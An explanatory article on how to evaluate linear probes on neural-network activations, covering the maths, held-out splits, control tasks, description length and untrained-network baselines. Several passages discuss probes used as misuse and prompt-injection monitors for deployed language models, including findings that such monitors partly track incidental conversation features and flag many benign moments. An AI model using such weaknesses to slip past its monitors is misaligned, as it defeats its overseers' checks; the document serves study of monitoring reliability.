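# Evaluating linear probes: what a successful probe shows about a neural network, and which controls it needs

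## What is a linear probe, and what claims are made from it?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the values a neural network computes internally, to predict some property of the network's input or output. The property might be the tense of a sentence, or whether a statement is true. Training the probe doesn't change the network. Companies that run large language models use probes to watch for misuse. When a probe predicts well, researchers often conclude that the network represents the property, but it is less clear how much a good score shows, because several weaker explanations can produce the same score.

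### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. We can treat an activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a statement of 20 tokens produces 640 activations, each with 4,096 numbers.

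In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, write this as r(l+1) = r(l) + Δ(l), where r(l) is the stream as it enters layer l and Δ(l) is that layer's output. Most probes read the stream because later layers take their input from it. Researchers still have to choose which layer and token to probe. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, probe the last token before the model replies, while other teams average the probe's score over every token of the prompt.

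### The formula and two ways to fit it

Write h for the activation. The probe has one weight for each entry of h, collected in a vector w, and a single constant b:

score = w·h + b

The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far h lies along it. A logistic function then squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1:

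p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives p = 0.5, and large positive scores give values near 1, but this does not show that p can be interpreted as a probability.

Logistic regression finds w and b by minimising a penalty summed over labelled examples, which is −log p for each example that has the property and −log(1 − p) for each that lacks it. This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The other common method needs no search. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples to get the mean-difference direction. A natural choice of b puts the zero point halfway between the two averages.

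An example with six statements in a two-dimensional activation space shows how the two recipes can give different results. The activations of the three true statements average (2, 2) and those of the three false ones average (1, 1), so the mean difference is w = (1, 1). Putting the boundary through the midpoint, (1.5, 1.5), gives b = −3.

| Statement | Activation | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A | (2, 0) | −1 | 0.27 |
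| True B | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| True C | (2, 4) | 3 | 0.95 |
| False D | (1, −1) | −3 | 0.05 |
| False E | (1, 0) | −2 | 0.12 |
| False F | (1, 4) | 2 | 0.88 |

With a threshold of p = 0.5, this probe classifies four of the six statements correctly and gets A and F wrong. The usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Here there are nine true–false pairs. C scores higher than all three false statements, while A and B each score higher than D and E but lower than F. The probe therefore ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.78.

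Logistic regression does better on the same points. Every true statement has a first coordinate of 2 and every false one a first coordinate of 1, so the direction (1, 0) separates them completely, and logistic regression without a penalty on large weights heads for exactly that direction. The mean difference missed it because the true statements also happen to sit higher on the second coordinate. (With a heavy penalty on large weights and equal classes, logistic regression drifts back towards the mean difference, so the two methods are less far apart than they look.)

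AUROC depends only on the ranking, so neither b nor the length of w affects it. This makes it convenient for comparing probes, but a probe with a high AUROC can still have a useless threshold.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Suppose a second model represents the same six statements with the points rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). A frozen probe, which is the old w = (1, 0) applied unchanged, outputs −y and gets an AUROC of 0.33, worse than chance. A refitted probe, which is trained on the new activations, learns the direction (0, 1) and gets an AUROC of 1.0.

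Both results are correct. The refitted probe tests whether some direction in the new model separates true from false, and the frozen one tests whether the old direction still does. High scores from probes refitted at every layer therefore don't show that the layers share one direction. Rotations in real models can be smaller than 90°. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that frozen probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUROC on later versions of four model families, although the direction had turned by up to 35°.

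### Where probes came from and who uses them now

Alain and Bengio (2016) gave the method its name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They fitted a linear classifier to each layer of image-classification networks to predict the image's category, and compared these probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. In ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block they probed. Nothing in the training required the intermediate layers to make the categories linearly separable.

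Researchers in language processing had arrived at much the same idea. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the field, Belinkov (2021) traces it to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the fixed vectors used at the time to represent words. Researchers then probed translation models and vectors for whole sentences, and by 2019 they were probing for syntactic structure in models that represent each word in its context. Throughout, they used probes because the vectors were hard to interpret and testing for one simple property at a time seemed a way to begin understanding them.

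In 2026 the largest practical use of linear probes is monitoring. A deployed model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them adds almost no computation. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that linear probes perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the same company in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges and used less than a fortieth of the compute of the group's earlier classifier. Google has put misuse probes into its Gemini models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "activation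 classifiers" among the new safeguards but does not state whether they are linear.

Some newer monitors add to the plain formula. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) uses a small recurrent network that carries information forward from token to token. Its last step is still w·u + b, but u is now a set of features that the monitor has learned. On held-out conversations, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. Each was set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. Detection performance may be all that matters for a monitor, but the added network makes it harder to tell what the model represents, because the probe may be computing more of the answer itself.

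### One score, several claims

Suppose a team trains a linear probe on a model's activations for 1,000 statements about cities, half of them true, and reports an AUROC of 0.95. If the team computed this AUROC on the training statements, it supports almost nothing, because a linear probe with 4,096 weights can reproduce nearly any labelling of 1,000 points. Alain and Bengio warned that probe readings become meaningless when there are so many features that the probe overfits. Every claim worth making goes beyond the probe's fit to its training data, and people use the same AUROC to support several such claims.

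The most modest claim is that a probe can recover the property on new data. Anyone making this claim needs to specify the kind of new data, because a probe trained on statements about cities can succeed on new statements about cities but fail on statements about chemistry.

A probe's score also needs a baseline. Belinkov imagines a probing experiment that returns 87.8, which we can't call high or low without knowing what a weaker source of information would have scored. Weaker sources can do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio found that, in recognising handwritten digits, passing the images through an untrained network with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. So it is best to call a property "linearly recoverable" only when one linear map predicts it on new data of a stated kind, better than a stated baseline.

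A probe can pass both checks and still track something that merely accompanies the property. Kale and Vishwanath studied probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. On the standard test, these probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. A classifier given no data from inside the model, only seven numbers about the conversation such as the step reached and the length of the latest text, reached 0.91 to 0.98. When injected moments were compared with the same moments of the same tasks without the injection, the probes' median AUROC fell to 0.87 in applications they had been trained on. This is still well above chance, so the probes had detected part of the injection, but at the default threshold they also flagged a median of 80% of the injection-free moments.

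Other claims are about the direction the probe finds. One is that a direction found at layer 15 also works at layer 20, or on another kind of text, when the probe is frozen. Another is that the model uses what the probe reads. A high score alone doesn't show this, which Belinkov treats as the main limitation of the method, because the model and the probe are trained separately and the probe's score is computed without reference to the task the model performs. A team may also want to rely on the probe after the next round of training, when the activations will have changed.

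| Claim | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable on new data | The probe fits quirks of its sample | Held-out data, then data of a different kind; a calibration check if anyone reads scores as probabilities |
| More recoverable than from a baseline | The probe, an untrained network or the words alone would do as well | Control task with random labels; untrained network; text-only classifier |
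| Recoverable as itself | The probe tracks a nuisance variable | Examples in which the property and the nuisance variable come apart |
| Same direction elsewhere | Each layer or dataset has its own direction | Frozen probe on other layers and datasets |
| Used by the model | The information is present but idle | Erasure and steering |
| Stable when the model changes | Training moves or removes the direction | Frozen and refitted probes on the new model |

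Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because they don't build on one another in order. For example, a direction may work at every layer without affecting the model's output, or work at only one layer and affect the output strongly there.

### When a linear probe fails

The use of linear probes usually assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples to the strong version include the days of the week, which language models place on a circle, and numbers, which some models place along a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, and Lee and colleagues argue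 that a claim about linear representation is definite only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. According to Saurez and colleagues, one reason to expect linear representation is that parts of a transformer, including the final step that scores the next token, read the residual stream through linear maps. However, their theorem covers only features that such a map can already decode, so it can't be used to tell in advance which features those are.

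A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. Early work often treated it as strong evidence; Belinkov quotes one paper's claim that low accuracy "suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". Four points are enough for a counterexample. If a property holds at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and fails at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the two coordinates together determine the label, but every direction in the plane gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

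Something similar happened with OthelloGPT, a model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe reached 99%. The information about colour was therefore present even though the first probes did poorly. The players alternate, so a disc's colour can be worked out from whose it is and whether the move number is odd or even, and that combination has the same shape as the four points above.

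A linear probe can miss information that the model itself uses. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide modulo 97, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The output stage got about 95% of answers right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. Guessing would get about 1%, so the probe had recovered some of the information. In training runs where the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too.

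In 2016, Alain and Bengio found that linear probes improved with depth, even though the data-processing inequality says that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. The probes must therefore have been measuring how much of the information a linear classifier could use, rather than the total amount. The paper illustrates the difference with a photograph of a lion and the same kind of data as a dump of raw file bytes. The dump contains more information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the photograph. When a linear probe fails at one layer, it shows that no linear map fitted there, on that many examples and with those labels, recovered the property. The result may be different at another layer, since probes for some properties, including sentiment, do best in the middle of the network and worse towards the end.

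## Could the probe have learned the labels by itself?

How easily a probe can fit labels unrelated to the network depends on the number of examples and dimensions, and an exact formula exists for linear probes.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

There are 2^n ways to label n points as positive or negative. A labelling is linearly separable if some flat boundary has all the positive points on one side and all the negative points on the other. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the separable labellings, and the result became widely known through a journal paper he published in 1965. For a probe with an offset b in d dimensions, the count is

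2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m, and is zero when k is larger than m. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, so that no three lie on one line, no four on one plane, and so on for every flat subspace with fewer than d dimensions.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points extends to the new point in at least one way, since the new point falls on one side of the boundary. It extends in both ways if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension, so the count for n + 1 points in d dimensions is the count for n points in d dimensions plus the count for n points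 in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step produces the sum.

When n is at most d + 1, the sum includes every possible term and equals 2^(n−1), so the count is 2^n and the probe can fit every labelling. *The Capacity of a Bump*, a paper on the capacity of simple networks, states that with d + 2 points the probe can fit all but two labellings. For the four corners of a square, these two labellings give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. One of them was the earlier example of a property no linear probe can find.

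Suppose a team has 450 prompts, each with an activation of 4,096 numbers. A probe fits the labels if it solves 450 equations, one per prompt, that set w·h + b to 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. With 4,097 unknowns, a solution exists for each of the roughly 3 × 10^135 possible labellings, so training accuracy can reach 100% even if the labels come from coin flips. (A heavy penalty on large weights can keep accuracy below 100%, and no probe can fit two identical prompts with different labels.) More data helps only in large amounts. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can still fit about 98% of all labellings of 8,000 examples. The share is exactly half at 8,194 examples and about 1% at 8,400.

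Cover called a new point ambiguous if one boundary that fits the training labels puts it on the positive side and another puts it on the negative side. When n is no larger than d, every new point in general position is ambiguous, so a probe that fits 450 prompts perfectly could classify the 451st either way. If the labels are random, about half of new points are ambiguous even with 12,288 training points, three times the number of dimensions. If a probe does classify new prompts correctly, the data must have a pattern and the fitting method must have picked a boundary that follows it.

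### Held-out data and near-copies

The usual safeguard is to keep some examples out of training and score the probe only on those. If the labels are coin flips, held-out accuracy will be close to 50% however well the probe fit the training data. How close depends on the size of the test set. With 90 held-out prompts, chance typically moves accuracy about five percentage points up or down.

This safeguard fails when the held-out examples are near-copies of the training examples. Suppose the 450 prompts are 150 facts, each phrased in three ways, and all three phrasings of a fact share one random label. If the team holds out a random fifth of the prompts, about 96% of them have at least one other phrasing in the training set. A probe that has memorised the label for each training fact gets those right and half of the rest by chance, so its accuracy is about 98%. If the team instead holds out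 a fifth of the facts, with all their phrasings, the probe's accuracy drops to 50%.

The data should be split by whatever might carry a label from the training set to the test set. In a dataset about cities, that could be the fact or the city. It could also be the template, such as "The city of X is in Y", if some templates have a higher proportion of true statements than others. Memorising cities can even push the probe's test score below chance. If every city appears in one true and one false statement, a probe that learns "Paris means true" from one of them in training will get the other wrong in the test set.

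Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced an extreme case of this problem in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They probed two language models at every token of the models' step-by-step reasoning. Most of the 25 tasks had only 250 questions, but with Llama 3.1 8B each question produced about 185 activations on average, and activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated. The researchers split the questions into five groups and tested each group with a probe trained on the other four, so no probe was tested on a chain used to train it. They also chose the penalty on large weights using only the training groups. Choosing it by the test score would have indirectly fitted the probe to the test questions, and reporting only the best of many layers has a similar effect.

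### What shuffled labels can detect

A common check is to shuffle the labels across all examples, retrain the probe and test it again. On held-out data, this check can't measure how much the probe can memorise, although people sometimes describe it that way. Shuffling makes each held-out label independent of everything the probe has seen, so a probe with a billion weights would do no better than one with ten.

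If the shuffled score is clearly above chance, the pipeline has leaked the test labels. For example, a script might balance the classes by copying examples before it splits the data, which puts the same example, with the same shuffled label, in both the training and test sets. The check is quick and worth running, but it misses the near-copies described above, because shuffling prompt by prompt gives the three phrasings of a fact unrelated labels and so removes the pattern the probe could have exploited.

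In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes on a model's vectors for two countries to predict whether the countries share a border. As a control, they used randomly permuted labels. Across six models, accuracy was 81% to 87% with the real labels and 49% to 52% with the permuted ones. They reported the difference as selectivity, which here is about the same as accuracy minus chance. A probe might do well on this task partly by learning that some countries, such as China, have many neighbours. The control can't detect this, because China no longer has more neighbours than other countries once the labels are permuted.

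### Control tasks

Random labels can measure memorisation on held-out data only if they depend on something that appears in both the training and held-out data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built such labels for part-of-speech tagging, the task of marking each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed tag, drawn at random from 45. If "ran" drew the tag for adjectives, every occurrence of "ran" counted as an adjective, in both training and test sentences. The control tags had roughly the same frequencies as the real ones. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, so it has to guess the tag of any word missing from the training data.

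Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on nearly 40,000 sentences of newspaper text, using activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have a hidden layer between the activation and the answer.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
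|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes perform almost equally well on the real task. On the control task, the large network learned almost 93% of the arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% on the real task is poor evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. The linear probe still learned 71% of the arbitrary tags, so using a linear probe reduces memorisation but does not prevent it. Limiting the probe to ten dimensions reduced memorisation further, with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

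Selectivity was negative on a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on. The control rule arbitrarily assigned each word one target for all its occurrences, which was either the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on real grammar and 93.0% on the arbitrary rule.

Low selectivity shows that the probe could have reached its score by memorising words, but it doesn't show that the probe did so. High selectivity makes memorisation a less likely explanation, but the probe could still have used cues that extend to unseen words, such as the "-ly" ending of many adverbs. The control task doesn't test for this, because its labels have no such cues.

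The control score also depends on the activations. When Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily from the first layer and use this to predict its part of speech. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy is weak evidence that it represents grammar better.

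In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested whether control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. They ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. The linear probe's accuracy fell from 48.8% on the trained model to 35.8% on the random one, and that of a probe with a hidden layer fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. If the control measured only the probe's own ability to learn, accuracy would be the same on both models. Li and colleagues also tested a prompting method, which trains a prefix to place before the text and takes the answer from the model's own output. Its control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%, barely above the 6.6% from always guessing the most common tag.

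Selectivity is easiest to interpret when the probes being compared read the same activations. If one layer or model has higher selectivity than another, it may represent the property better, or it may only make individual words harder to identify. Publishing the control score alongside selectivity lets readers see whether the difference comes from the real task or the control task.

### Control labels for reasoning traces

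The same design works for anything that recurs between training and test data. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, the recurring feature was a token's position in the chain of reasoning. To label each activation, they copied it into a second run in which the model had to answer the question immediately, and marked it positive if the model answered correctly. Averaged over tasks, 17% of activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B were positive. Linear probes predicted these labels with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen. However, activations from early in the chain were positive more often than later ones, so a probe could score above chance just by estimating a token's position.

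Two controls test whether the probe could have learned the labels by itself. One follows Hewitt and Liang and gives every activation at a given position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so that each position keeps its true success rate but nothing else about the activation predicts the label.

| Mean over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
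|---|---|---|
| AUROC on real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| AUROC, one random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Selectivity against it | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| AUROC, labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against it | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The shuffle within positions addresses the worry more directly, since it measures how much the probe gains from the actual success rates. The gain is small, about 0.05 or less above chance. Selectivity against this control was positive for all 50 probes, although for Qwen on a task about judging causes it was only 0.042, with an AUROC of 0.52. Position therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success. Question difficulty might explain more. The shuffle moves labels between questions, so a probe that had learned to recognise easy questions would also look selective.

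### Description length

Control tasks measure how well a probe does in the end. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to get there. Imagine a sender who knows all the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, because a label that the probe already expects costs few bits. The total length is

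L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability assigned by the probe trained on the first i blocks. The sum runs over all later blocks. Sending n labels without a probe takes n log₂ K bits.

For example, take 800 true-or-false labels and two properties, A and B. The table gives the probability that the probe assigns to each correct label, which we assume is the same for every label in a block, and the resulting code length.

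| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Property A | Property B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | nothing | 0.50, 100 bits | 0.50, 100 bits |
| Next 100 | 100 labels | 0.90, 15 bits | 0.55, 86 bits |
| Next 200 | 200 labels | 0.95, 15 bits | 0.70, 103 bits |
| Last 400 | 400 labels | 0.97, 18 bits | 0.97, 18 bits |
| Total | | 148 bits | 307 bits |

The code for B is twice as long as the code for A because the probe needed far more examples to learn B. Someone who looked only at the final probe would miss this difference and call the two properties equally well represented.

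Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's task, using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, while the code lengths were much further apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. On the word vectors that ELMo starts from, before it takes context into account, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), yet their code was still longer (302 kilobits against 173). Of the ten probe sizes tested on these vectors, eight gave higher accuracy on the random tags, but the code for the random tags was never shorter than the code for the real ones.

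The method trains an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data, and it works equally well for a linear probe. Anything a probe can learn quickly, including surface cues, shortens the code. Near-copies in successive blocks also shorten it, so examples that an ordinary split would keep together need to stay in the same block.

### Should the probe be weak or strong?

Control tasks and description length both count it against a result if the probe had to do a lot of learning. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite policy, which is to use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

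I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the expected log-loss of any probe on new data is at least that large. Subtracting this loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the activation carries about the label, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this "a false dichotomy", because the two are the same on their definition.

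Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control task itself. The best possible strategy for it is a lookup table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. The two groups also interpreted the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang's neural network probe often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals, and did so more than their linear probe. They took this as a sign that a powerful probe combines cues in ways that may not reflect the model. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the network probe made fewer errors overall, so its mistakes were a reason to train a better probe.

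Pimentel and colleagues' definition has the problem that every layer counts as containing the same amount of information about grammar. By the data-processing inequality, the activations can't contain more of this information than the sentence does. They can't contain less either if no two sentences produce the same activations, because the sentence could then in principle be recovered from them. Pimentel and colleagues themselves concluded that probing with perfect probes would teach us about language but not about the network.

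Pimentel and colleagues compared activations from BERT, a language model from Google, with fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word whatever its context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech, because they determine the word and therefore its fastText vector. But the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about part of speech. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to limited training data, from which a probe can't fully learn to recover the word. Even a deep probe's results thus partly reflected how easy the information was to extract, and they urged the field to define ease of extraction properly.

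A definition had appeared two months earlier. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of intercepted messages in code. These have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use, and define usable information as

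I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is the quantity that a linear probe estimates.

Suppose a layer represents each input as a corner of a square, with coordinates x and y equal to 0 or 1. If the four corners are equally likely and opposite corners share a label, the coordinates determine the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the linear probe with the lowest log loss gives each label a probability of 1/2 at every corner, so the linearly usable information is 0. Now suppose the next layer keeps x and y and adds their product as a third coordinate. The linear combination x + y − 2xy equals 1 for one label and 0 for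 the other, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information hasn't changed, but the layer has computed a product that a linear probe couldn't compute from x and y. This is how Alain and Bengio's probes could improve with depth.

The choice of V should depend on the claim. A team that wants to know whether an attacker could recover private data from stored activations should train the strongest probe it can, as Pimentel and colleagues recommend. A linear V suits claims about what later parts of a transformer could read directly from the residual stream.

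A team that measures usable information still needs the other controls. Usable information is defined for the best predictor in V over all possible data, but a team has only a sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, which shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for more complex sets of predictors. Usable information also includes what a probe gains by linearly identifying the word and assigning its usual part of speech. To exclude that gain, a team can measure how much the activation improves predictions when the predictor is already given the word. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a quantity of this kind, the information about a label that is usable beyond some other variable.

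## Would an untrained network do as well?

Even if a probe passes every test for memorisation, its score may not reflect anything the network learned. A network with random weights also transforms its input, and a linear probe may do better on the transformed input than on the raw input, as Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network to measure how much of the score comes from training.

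### Drug-likeness without training

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, probed SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known chemical reactions. Its training rewarded molecules with a high drug-likeness score, calculated with a standard formula from properties such as size and polarity. They collected the network's activations for 32,054 molecules and trained linear probes for eleven chemical properties. For numerical properties, they measured success by R², the share of the property's variance that the probe's predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

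The probes reached an R² of 0.996 for molecular size and 0.586 for drug-likeness, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance. The team then repeated the test with a split in which no test molecule shared its core structure with a training molecule. R² changed by 0.001 for drug-likeness and fell by no more than 0.057 for any property, so near-copies of training molecules hadn't inflated the scores.

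Next they built the same architecture with random weights, fed it the same molecules and ran the same probes. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.581. Training raised the score by at most 0.036 on any of the eleven properties, and the untrained network did slightly better on size and weight. Standard chemical descriptors, without a network, scored 0.612 for drug-likeness on the random split. All eleven properties are functions of the molecule's structure, which is the network's input, and even a network with random weights preserves enough of that structure for a linear probe to use.

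Training clearly changed this network, because the trained version generates high-scoring molecules that chemists could make and the untrained version can't. The match therefore shows that these probes are insensitive to what training did. It doesn't show that training taught the network nothing, and it doesn't make the properties any less recoverable from the trained network. Someone who only wants to predict a molecule's size from the activations can still do so. But nobody can cite the 0.586 as evidence that the network learned chemistry. (A S and colleagues tried only one random initialisation, and only on the random split, though a gap of 0.005 is unlikely to become important with another draw.)

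### Giving both probes the same budget

A matched-capacity baseline is a second probe that differs from the first only in the source of its features. Researchers use the same probe family, number of inputs and number of training examples for both, search over the same penalties, and try the same number of layers. A mismatch in any of these can create a gap in performance that looks like an effect of training the network.

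The effect of width is easy to see in work on sentence vectors. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, started from pretrained word vectors of 300 numbers each and classified questions by the type of answer they ask for. Pooling the word vectors into one vector of 300 numbers gave 81.5% accuracy. InferSent, a trained sentence encoder with 4,096 outputs, gave 90.8%, which suggests that training the encoder was worth about nine points. But when Wieting and Kiela multiplied the word vectors by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers and pooled those, accuracy was 88.8%. Training was therefore worth about two points at equal width. Across ten tasks, InferSent beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points, and SkipThought, which took about a month to train, fell 0.4 points behind it. (SkipThought used older word vectors, so that comparison is somewhat unfair to it.)

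Widening features this way helps only if there is a nonlinear step, such as taking the maximum over the words or replacing negative numbers with zero. Without one, the 4,096 outputs are linear combinations of the original 300 features, and a linear probe could compute those itself.

When two trained models have different widths, the simplest solution is to compare each model's gain over its own untrained twin. A team can also shrink the wider model's activations to the narrower width. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, so it can discard a property that varies little. A random projection doesn't favor directions with high variance, but it loses some information along every direction. With either method, the team needs to shrink the untrained twin's activations in the same way.

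The number of examples used to train the probe can reverse the conclusion. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. Their probes had one hidden layer and predicted parts of speech and "supertags", a set of 1,327 finer labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. The table compares their language model trained on the most text with the first layer of an untrained network, and with a rule that gives every word its most common tag.

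| Accuracy | All labels | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, trained | 96.9% | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Part of speech, untrained | 93.7% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Part of speech, most common tag | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Supertags, trained | 93.1% | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Supertags, untrained | 85.4% | 77.0% | 60.9% |
| Supertags, most common tag | 71.6% | 68.3% | 62.3% |

With all the labels, the untrained network scores only three points below the trained one on parts of speech. With 1% of the labels, a few hundred sentences, it scores twenty points below and does worse than the simple rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighbouring words from the untrained activations and memorising which combinations go with which tag, which takes many examples. They tested this by training probes to name the neighbouring words, and the probes did better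 on the untrained networks than on any trained one. A team that compares trained and untrained networks at only one dataset size may therefore miss most of the difference, but plotting both scores against the number of examples shows it, for much the same reason that description length does.

The penalty on large weights can also favour the trained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed DINOv3, an image model from Meta, for the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes. Activations from untrained networks had 14 to 29 times less variance than those from trained ones. A probe therefore needs larger weights to get the same predictions from them, and a fixed penalty suppresses those weights. With the same fixed penalty, the mean R² was 0.88 for the trained DINOv3 and 0.33 for the untrained one. When the researchers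 chose the penalty separately for each network by cross-validation, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, which reduced the gap from 0.55 to 0.25.

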